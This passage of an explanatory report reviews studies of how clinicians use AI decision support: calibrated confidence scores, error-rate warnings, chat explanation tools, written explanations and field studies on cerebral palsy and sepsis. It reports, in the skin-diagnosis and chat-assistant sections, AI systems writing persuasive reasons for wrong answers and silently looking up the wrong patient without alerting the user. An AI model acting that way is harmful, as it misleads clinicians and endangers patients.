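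The word "confidence" can also mislead. For a model that chooses between two answers, it usually means the probability of the more likely answer, so a 5% risk of disease is the same as 95% confidence in "no disease". A screen that shows both figures repeats the same information, and a physician could easily take the second figure as support for the first.

### What a calibrated 60% means

A predicted probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event occurs among cases given that probability. Of 100 patients given a 60% probability of having a condition, about 60 should have it.

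To check this, a hospital takes past patients whose outcomes it knows and whom the developers did not use for training. It groups them by estimate and compares the average estimate in each group with the share who had the condition. These figures are invented:

| Model's estimate | Patients | Average estimate | Had the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 700 | 8% | 7% |
| 25% to 50% | 150 | 36% | 32% |
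| 50% to 75% | 100 | 60% | 50% |
| Above 75% | 50 | 85% | 70% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each group by its size:

error = Σ (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |average estimate − share with the condition|

Here it comes to about 3 percentage points, but that figure mostly reflects patients in the lowest group, whom nobody was going to treat anyway. In the group where the physician has to decide, the estimates are 10 points too high. Even that gap is uncertain, because with 100 patients and a true rate of 60%, chance alone could produce anywhere from about 50 to 70 cases.

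A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If 20% of all patients have the condition, a model that gives everyone a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the physician distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Good overall calibration can also hide errors in small groups. For example, if 60 of the 100 patients given a 60% risk have the condition, the model appears well calibrated. But if 10 of those 100 had a recent seizure and only 2 of the 10 have the condition, the right figure for patients in that group is 20%.

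Many models' confidence scores need correcting before they are displayed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and that their high-confidence predictions are often wrong. Developers can use past cases to convert the raw output into a better estimate. In an example from *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), this correction lowers the displayed confidence from 82% to 72%.

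A correction that works at one hospital can fail at another. Suppose the condition affects 20% of patients at the hospital where the model was developed but only 10% at the hospital that buys it. At the first hospital, the invented patient's findings multiply the odds by 6, from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. At the second, the same findings raise the odds from 0.11 to 0.67, a probability of 40%. The screen there still shows 60%, but only about 40 of every 100 patients with that estimate will have the condition.

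The second hospital can correct for this if it knows its own rate. The problem is harder if the same findings mean something different there. For example, its ambulance crews may give fluids early, so very sick patients arrive with normal blood pressure. Adjusting for the average rate won't fix that, so the hospital has to repeat the whole check on its own patients.

### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

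Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested how people use well-calibrated confidence scores. They recruited 72 people online to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts from the 1994 US census such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged 40 people, each time making their own prediction and then choosing between it and the model's. Half the participants also saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals.

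The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of model confidence between 50% and 100%. People who didn't see the model's confidence switched to its prediction about equally often at every level. Those who did see it switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch a little less when it was below 60%. This held even for participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. The display made people's trust better calibrated, as intended.

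Showing people the model's confidence made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final decisions. People averaged 65% accuracy on their own, and the model averaged 75%.

In a second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart of SHAP scores instead of the confidence message. Zhang and colleagues hoped people would sense that the model was unsure when no bar stood out. Instead, participants switched about equally often at every level of confidence. Nine people are too few to support firm conclusions about explanations, but the researchers found the effect of confidence with comparison groups of the same size.

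### Why the user has to know something the model doesn't

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases people found hard were also hard for the model. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few decisions. When its confidence was low, people were unsure too, and their own answers were no better than the model's.

Suppose the model diagnoses the condition in all 100 patients given a confidence score of 60%. It is correct for about 60 of them. A physician who notices the low confidence and rejects every diagnosis is correct for about 40. The score indicates that many of the diagnoses are wrong, but not which ones. If she knows which ten patients had a seizure and rejects the diagnosis only for them, she is correct for about 8 of those ten and 58 of the rest. That makes 66 in all, six more than the model, because she knows about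 the seizures. She can use the confidence score to decide where to look for such facts.

The experiment was designed to give some participants an advantage over the model by withholding marital status from it and telling them so. Marital status was the most important of the eight facts, but without it the model's accuracy on test data fell only from 84% to 83%. The advantage was therefore small, evidently because the other facts made up for most of the loss.

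Other experiments have had better results. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that showing people information about the AI's uncertainty could improve their decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which overstating the AI's confidence could make people more accurate. But overstating confidence is persuasion again, and it would take away the physician's best clue about which answers to doubt.

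### Confidence scores in breast cancer diagnosis

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested confidence displays on 28 US professionals, mostly radiologists. The participants classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant in five stages of ten images each. They worked without AI in the first stage, saw its diagnosis in the second, and also saw its probability for each of the three answers in the third. The last two stages added the tumour's location and markings showing where the AI's confidence in it was higher or lower. The AI's overall accuracy was 81%.

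For the analysis, the researchers called the AI's confidence high if its top probability was at least 90%, and low otherwise. The table compares results at each confidence level with those from the stage that showed a diagnosis without probabilities. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | −0.16* | +0.10 |
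| Agreement with the AI (five-point scale) | −0.19* | +0.11 |
| Accuracy (percentage points) | −8.7 | −1.5* |
| Time per diagnosis | Longer* | No significant change |

Low confidence made participants more cautious, much as it had in the income experiment. The claim about high confidence has weaker support. The paper's abstract reports that high confidence scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, but the increase in trust wasn't significant. The paper also reports a 1.5-point drop in accuracy as significant but an 8.7-point drop as not significant, which is strange and may be a misprint. Rezaeian and colleagues did not report separately how often participants accepted the AI's wrong diagnoses, so over-reliance is an inference.

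All participants completed the stages in the same order, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the later stages. Participants reported significantly more stress when the display combined probabilities with the tumour's location, but not more mental effort.

A low confidence score can prompt users to take a second look, but a wrong prediction made with high confidence gives no such prompt. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) asked five medical experts to classify blood cells with an AI that gave uncertainty scores, and found that the scores alone did not prevent overconfidence. Adding explanations of the uncertainty lowered the experts' confidence in wrong predictions that the AI had marked as uncertain. For wrong predictions marked as certain, the results were mixed, and some experts became more confident because the AI's explanations of uncertainty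 matched their own doubts. The study had only five participants and nine questions, so its results suggest a risk but don't reliably measure its size.

### Clinicians' own confidence in an autism study

When a tool doesn't show how uncertain its model is, clinicians have to judge for themselves whether a decision is sound. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well they do this. The tool it describes underlines sentences in a child's records that describe behaviour relevant to autism, counts them against the diagnostic criteria and suggests a decision. A slider makes the labelling stricter or more lenient, but the tool never shows the probabilities behind the labels.

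Twenty-one clinicians, ten of whom had not finished their medical training, each decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation. They had the tool for two of the four.

| Correct decisions | Tool's suggestion correct | Tool's suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Fully trained | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |
| All | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |

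The clinicians were no less confident when the suggestion was wrong than when it was correct, averaging 1.40 and 1.31 respectively on a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident). They were somewhat more confident with the tool than without it (1.33 versus 1.09, just short of significance) but less accurate (57.1% versus 66.7%, a difference that could be due to chance). *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* similarly found that the confidence of kidney specialists and obstetricians rose significantly with AI, while their accuracy did not.

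The contrast between 62.5% and 40.0% is based on ten decisions about two children and was not significant by itself. The difference between trainees and trained clinicians was significant, but the analysis seems to treat each person's two decisions as independent. For one of the children, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism. The tool suggested otherwise, and four of the six clinicians who used it for that child got the decision wrong. Leroy and colleagues now plan to show the model's certainty next to its labels. Their study supports trying this but doesn't show that it will work.

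### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

An overall error rate is easier to supply than a confidence score for every case, but people don't always act on it sensibly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been correct about 76% of the time, yet after seeing its answers they got only 49.8% right. The more confident they had been before seeing the AI's answer, the less likely they were to adopt it when it conflicted with their own.

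*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) examines the opposite problem, in which people follow an AI's advice even when it is obviously wrong. In three experiments, non-experts diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

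The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of stating the same error rate. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. Figures for the second experiment are averages across its two versions.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
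|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. This takes no extra effort and may help, but results with the two wordings did not differ significantly. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than students who received no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

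The general warning worked in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was on, and warned participants made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI advice. Once the AI was off, unwarned people still made significantly more errors than those who had never used it, while warned people did not. The difference between warned and unwarned people wasn't significant, so the protective effect is plausible but not established.

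The students' guesses about the AI's error rate suggest why such messages have limited power. Those who received no figure guessed that the AI was wrong 22.3% of the time, which was closer to the true 16.7% than the other two groups' guesses, yet they made the most mistakes by following it. They knew roughly how often it failed, but they needed to know which samples it failed on. None of the experiments tried a message with that information, such as "The AI often misjudges samples with a nearly even mix of colours."

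### Telling people where the AI fails

Ventura and colleagues did try to show people a particular weakness. They gave 418 UK adults 15 AI predictions about skin lesions, each with the two scores and a heat map. Before starting, four groups saw either no example predictions, confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's output a lot.

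Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The examples alone made little difference. People who had learned about the weakness differed significantly from those who saw no examples, but only on three of the six trust comparisons and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Their answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the AI were no better calibrated.

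The particular 15 predictions that participants happened to see explained about a third of the variation in calibration, while what they had learned beforehand explained about 3%. The researchers conclude that experience matters more than instructions. However, some of that third probably comes from how calibration is measured. The AI did better on some sets of cases than on others, so a person who gave every prediction the same rating would have looked well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. Calibration also did not visibly improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, since nobody told participants the correct diagnoses.

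This experiment measured ratings by members of the public rather than medical decisions. A physician may use a stated limit better because she can connect it to what she knows about the patient, and the wording should help her do that. "The model has no data on seizures" is more useful to her than "small changes to the image can alter the result", because it matters for a few patients she can identify, whereas the second warning is true of every photograph. If the hospital record lists seizures, the dashboard could show the note only for patients who have had them, so that she doesn't learn to skip it. Rules that require developers to disclose limits don't guarantee that users see the relevant one when they need it.

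### Percentages, counts, labels and silence

The same uncertainty can appear on the screen in several forms. Few experiments have compared them on clinicians.

| Format | Example | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "60%" | 28 breast-care professionals (Rezaeian and colleagues) |
| Count | "Correct 6 times out of 10" | Members of the public (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Band or verbal label | "Likely", "low confidence" | Clinicians have used a labelled colour bar, but without a comparison format |
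| Set of answers | "Pneumonia or heart failure" | Members of the public (Cresswell and colleagues) |
| Abstention | "The model defers to you" | 259 clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) |

Percentages are compact, and a physician can compare them with a treatment threshold. Zhang and colleagues used counts because earlier research had found them easier to understand, but counts can also leave the reader with arithmetic to do. One display in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* shows that of 100 similar samples, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The reader has to calculate that about 71% of the AI's benign calls would be correct.

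Bands and labels are quicker to read and suit clinicians who dislike probabilities. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore overly complex uncertainty information and treat the output as simply right or wrong. But a label hides how close a case is to the boundary. In the breast cancer analysis, 89% counted as low confidence, and the diabetes dashboard described earlier labels a 49% risk "low". Showing the number next to the label avoids most of this problem and takes up almost no space.

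A dashboard can show uncertainty by listing more possible diagnoses when a case is harder to diagnose. With conformal prediction, developers choose a coverage rate, such as 90%, and the system lists enough diagnoses to include the right one in 90% of cases. An easy case might get one diagnosis and a hard case four. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. However, the 90% is an average over all cases, and a plain list doesn't show which diagnosis is most likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way to use these lists.

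Abstention means withholding a prediction when it might do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with clinicians from nine US states, who chose treatments for patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them. The AI scored each disease from 0 to 100 on a colour bar from "unlikely" to "likely".

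In cases the AI mostly got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its scores. When the system withheld those scores and indicated that it was deferring to the clinicians, their accuracy partly recovered. But they also left significantly more patients without needed treatment than when they worked without AI. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before. Perhaps they took a missing score to mean the disease was absent, even though all the clinicians had first confirmed that it did not. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this illness, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

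Their system decided what to withhold using the patients' true diagnoses, which no hospital will have in advance, so it hid every wrong prediction along with a few correct ones. A real system has to use something like the model's confidence instead. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes showing clinicians only the answers to medical image questions that are above a confidence threshold. That would remove many doubtful suggestions, but it would still show high-confidence errors, and clinicians might trust those more because they had passed the filter.

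## Explanations in written text and chat

A physician can type "Why is this patient's risk so high?" and get an answer from a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) instead of searching a dashboard for the right chart.

The language model can produce that answer in two ways. It can write the reasons itself, for example "High lactate and low blood pressure suggest poor circulation." Or it can interpret her question as a request for the SHAP scores and run the program that calculates them. Reasons it writes itself may have little to do with how the prediction model reached 60%. If it only runs other programs, it can't invent reasons for the estimate, but it can run the wrong program.

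### How the Explainability Assistant answers a question

Barbu and colleagues built a chat tool of the second kind, the Explainability Assistant, around a model that predicts coronary artery disease from 13 facts about a patient. Suppose a user asks what the model predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most. The software sends the language model this question, part of the earlier conversation and a list of 20 available functions. The language model replies with two function calls, `predict(patient_id=42)` and `feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)`, and a sentence telling the user what is about to happen. The system's server then runs the functions, and the results appear in a template that the developers wrote in advance, without being sent to the language model.

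This design prevents the language model from misquoting a score or playing down a risk, because the model writes its sentence before the result exists. It also keeps patient records and calculated scores away from the company that runs the model. That company still receives whatever the user types, so a physician who wrote "patient 42 had a seizure this morning" would be sending it patient data. The model also can't sum up the results. One user noticed that the assistant tended to return a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor.

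The language model can also misinterpret the question. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 requests. The best, a version of Google's Gemma 4, responded with the right functions and details 90% of the time, and the worst 72%. When a request didn't specify a patient, two of the models sometimes looked up patient 0 or patient 1 without alerting the user. A physician could then read an accurate explanation of the wrong patient's risk. She could catch the mistake only by checking the patient number in the function calls listed on the screen.

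Even if the language model interprets the question correctly, the explanation can be poor. The templates pass on whatever the tools produce, including tidy SHAP scores for a wrong prediction. The heart disease model was right for 80% of 60 test patients. A participant who had worked in Estonia pointed out that the model also uses an X-ray finding that general practitioners there can't obtain.

### Five people compare chat with a dashboard

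Barbu and colleagues compared the assistant with a conventional dashboard that offered the same prediction model, SHAP scores, counterfactuals and what-if analysis. They recruited ten people but discarded five submissions that showed signs of AI-written answers or other misconduct. The remaining five had healthcare backgrounds and included a radiotherapist and a final-year medical student. Each answered six questions with each tool, about different patients. Four of the questions had fairly clear answers:

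| Task | Correct with chat | Correct with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Report a patient's prediction | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Say what changing one input would do | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Name the factor that contributed most | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Describe the model (chat) or its data (dashboard) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The third row shows the largest difference. According to the researchers, all five dashboard users named the most important factor for patients in general instead of the one for the patient in question. But two of them wondered whether the answer was "average of population", which sounds like the starting value in a SHAP chart for a single patient. Those two may have been reading the right chart but been confused by its labels.

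One person using the chat tool thought that Gemini, the language model handling the conversation, was the model predicting heart disease. Someone who makes this mistake could judge the predictions by how well the chatbot writes.

The assistant's ratings for ease of use, clarity and self-reported understanding were typically two points higher on a five-point scale. Ratings for trust and likely future use were about equal, and the participant with the most clinical experience rated the two tools the same on everything. All three interviewees wanted a single tool that combined chat with a dashboard.

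Testing with five people can reveal that a label is confusing, but not how many clinicians it would confuse. If four out of five answer correctly, the true rate among similar users could be from about 28% to 99%. None of the questions asked whether a prediction was right, so the study also provides no evidence about over-reliance.

### Chat for diabetes and heart patients

*Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that pairs charts with a chat that bases its explanations on scientific evidence. The tool uses one language model to turn the user's question into a command for the analysis software, along with a general-purpose language model. Barbu and colleagues report that 30 healthcare professionals evaluated it. The chat supported a clearer understanding of the model's assessments,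 and the scientific evidence helped participants calibrate their trust. The study did not include a dashboard with the same explanations but no chat, so it can't show how much the chat contributed.

*Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) studied professionals who help patients reduce their cardiac risk. Their consultations last 20 minutes, and they valued getting a patient's figures quickly through chat. Chat also let people without training in data science run analyses they could not have done themselves. But one participant would consider no longer reviewing the raw data, where a clinician might notice that an answer is wrong.

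### Written reasons for skin diagnoses

The risk is greater when the language model writes the reasons itself. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this on 623 members of the public. Each person judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without AI. An image model correctly classified 10 of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned people to see its prediction and confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a separate language model, GPT-4V.

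People got 69.7% of the photographs right without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. So the text persuaded people rather than helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. It still produced the largest overall gain (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone) because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same with a weaker AI, adding the text would be worse than showing the prediction alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of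 the time. The extra loss when the AI was wrong was significant, but the overall differences between displays were not.

The written explanations treated ambiguous features as clear signs of disease more often than they described features that weren't there, which was rare. For example, when the AI classified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, the explanation noted that one half of the mole didn't match the other. GPT-4V wrote its text to support the image model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. The text also made people more confident in their own wrong answers, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might persuade people less.

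### Whether physicians resist better

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right in 11.5% of cases. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two increases was not significant. Wrong predictions barely changed accuracy, whichever explanation came with them.

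The researchers conclude that expertise protected the physicians. That is plausible, but when physicians get only about one case in nine right, their accuracy can't fall much. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one is relying on it too much, but her score stays the same.

The team also gave the task to 320 medical students to check whether its difficulty explained the result. More of the students were "deferential", which the researchers defined as being right only on cases where the AI was also right. But this definition partly measures skill, because someone who ignores the AI and gets only one easy case right would probably count as deferential too.

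Physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better with written reasons than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). But among physicians who received written reasons, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis, although final accuracy did not depend on the order. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Xuhai Xu says experts can check an explanation against what they know, while for less experienced users it may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

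Other evidence suggests that explanations can persuade physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, despite containing nontrivial errors.

### Step-by-step reasons and ranked lists

The format of the text may matter as much as who reads it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short case descriptions. The radiologists were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of text from GPT-4. The last two columns show how often radiologists followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and reasons were both right and when both were wrong.

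| Text | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% (top diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians catch errors, but the last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. They also followed 94% of the right diagnoses that came with wrong step-by-step reasons, which suggests they were often judging the diagnosis rather than the reasoning.

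Part of the gain came from GPT-4 making fewer mistakes when it wrote out its steps. The advantage over the other formats remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they instead adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

The ranked list put one diagnosis first as the best fit and explained why the others were less likely. Miller criticises this kind of one-sided explanation, so the list's poor result may not count against his proposal to show evidence for several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five diagnoses also made the list look complete, so radiologists may have stopped thinking of others. However, GPT-4 did not get the same patients wrong in every format, so the gap between 80% and 30% may partly reflect differences between those cases.

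GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians made better diagnoses when they used AI for a first or second opinion than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Links to sources

An obvious remedy for persuasive text is to link it to sources the reader can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 physicians in dermatology used such links. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. Before giving a final answer, they rated whether each passage supported the model's answer.

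Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. There was no group that saw the AI's answer without sources, and none that simply reconsidered the question, so the study can't show how much the sources helped. It does show when physicians changed their minds:

| Starting point | What the physician did | A passage seemed supportive | No passage did |
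|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | Switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong | Kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had reason to pay attention to the passages, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supportive passage, compared with 66% of the others. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

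Those 23 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the quality of the passages, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

Where sources appear on the screen may also matter. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays on US policy questions with the help of a chatbot that used one of four source layouts. One layout showed a source only when the user pointed at its citation, while another kept sources in a sidebar beside the sentences that cited them. When the chatbot's answers contained many citations, sidebar users scored higher on critical thinking and on combining evidence. However, the critical-thinking scores came from an automated assessment, and writing an essay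 is very different from noticing a wrong diagnosis.

A sidebar makes a source easier to read, but the physician still has to judge whether the source proves the point. For the invented patient, a guideline passage linking high lactate to a shortage of oxygen would be accurate and relevant but would not rule out the seizure as the cause of the high lactate. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source establishes the answer or only covers the same subject. They also suggest requiring a check before a physician revises her answer, though their experiment tested neither idea.

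## Fitting the display to how professionals decide

Most experiments on AI decision support give people a finished display and count their right and wrong answers. These experiments can show that a display fails, but they seldom show what its designers should have built instead. Studies that observe professionals at work or interview them can show what information they look for and how they use it. These studies are small and rarely measure whether decisions improved, so they are more useful for suggesting designs than for testing them.

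### Nine infants and a prediction graph

For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following a Norwegian team building an AI system to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. The model analyses a three-minute video of an infant and outputs a risk from 0 to 100%. Treatment works better if it starts before six months of age, but clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only between the ages of one and two. Nine in ten infants in the hospital's screening programme don't have the condition, so an early answer could also spare many parents years of worry.

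The developers assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked. They tried several technical explanation methods, but none gave clinicians a satisfactory explanation. They also asked clinicians what they would need to trust the model, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups. So the team showed three clinicians the bare risk score to see what they would ask. The hospital allowed the clinicians to see each infant's score only after they had decided on that infant's further treatment.

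The model estimated a 1% risk for the first infant, and the clinicians agreed and asked no questions. It gave the second infant the same estimate, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs and planned another examination in three months. One of them asked whether she could see what in the video had led to the model's estimate.

The developers got the idea for their display from watching clinicians disagree. One clinician had noticed signs of cerebral palsy in an infant's video, and her two colleagues hadn't. She barely argued, but replayed the same ten seconds three times, pointing at the screen, until they saw the signs too. The developers realised that the model could help in such discussions by marking which parts of the video to replay, so they built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window.

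The third infant had an overall risk of 8%. The clinicians had seen no signs of cerebral palsy and wondered why the figure wasn't lower. The graph showed the risk rising near the end, so they replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little by itself. The fist was a possible explanation for the 8%, but it didn't give them a reason to change their assessment.

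The eighth infant was the real test, because the model put the risk at 76% and the clinicians thought it was low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a structured assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

They considered the model's estimate without deferring to it, which is about the best response one could hope for. But the paper doesn't give this infant's final diagnosis, so we can't tell whether it was the right response. If the 76% was a false alarm, the closer watch burdened the family unnecessarily.

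### Evaluative requirements

Sporsem and colleagues conclude that developers should identify "evaluative requirements". These specify what evidence a system must show and what users must be able to do with it, so that users can form and test their own hypotheses by comparing the AI's output with their own assessment. For example, a conventional requirement might be that the system explains which movements raised the score, while an evaluative requirement would be that the clinician can find and replay the seconds in which the score was high.

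The name comes from Miller's evaluative AI, though the graph fits his proposal only loosely. The system still gives one overall risk, and the clinicians saw it after they had decided, so it worked more like a second opinion. But the graph does show the low-risk parts of the video as well as the high-risk ones, so it does more than justify the score.

The clinicians never used the graph alongside a technical explanation such as a display of feature scores, so the case doesn't prove that technical explanations are useless. The graph is also a kind of explanation, like a heat map that marks moments instead of regions. One developer told the researchers that the output, rather than explainable AI, had convinced the clinicians. More likely, the graph succeeded because these clinicians already judged infants by replaying short stretches of video, so it pointed them to something they knew how to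 check.

However, it only shows them when the risk went up. The clinicians saw a clenched fist and compared it with what the model had detected, but the model could have been responding to something else at that moment, such as a leg movement or the camera shaking. Sporsem and colleagues call this risk an illusion of understanding. Clinicians who believe that the model reasons as they do may check it less carefully, and may blame themselves when its assessment differs from theirs. The specialist's reaction to the 76% shows how easily that could happen, although she did check.

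Replaying videos also takes time, which may disappoint managers who bought the system to save time. The evidence comes from a study of three clinicians and nine infants. Two authors were also informants, and the hospital and university may profit from the system.

### Eight kinds of information about sepsis

The graph gave clinicians one kind of information, while *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds for treating sepsis. The researchers first observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, without any AI, and interviewed clinicians about their hardest cases. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while choosing treatments for four complicated patients from real hospital records, with AI support for three of the four.

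The physicians had to decide whether to give fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) or diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid). For each patient, a model found the 100 most similar past patient states, and the displays used information from those states.

| Information | How it affected physicians' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shares with similar patients | No effect observed |
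| Features that are unusual for such patients | Led them to look into contradictory signs |
| Risk score | A high or low risk could confirm a plan; a middling one encouraged a small trial treatment |
| Whether risk differed between treatment plans | Helped them choose, or reassured them that either plan was reasonable |
| How often earlier clinicians chose a plan | Reassured them if it was common, and raised doubts if it was rare |
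| Whether earlier clinicians mostly chose the same plan | Tipped close decisions; a lack of consensus suggested there was no single right answer |
| A mention of a possible plan | Led them to consider it |
| A recommended plan | They accepted, adapted or rejected it, mostly according to their own assessment |

The unusual features produced one of the more encouraging results. For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason to limit fluids, but the case notes mentioned a recent heart scan showing no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for further evidence, decided the old problem had resolved, and concluded she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre.

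Merely mentioning a treatment also had a surprisingly large effect. For another patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the twelve then gave them. The displays presented diuretics in different ways, and some didn't recommend anything. The mention may have reminded physicians of a good option or led them to consider a bad one. The study didn't measure whether the decisions were any good, so we can't tell which.

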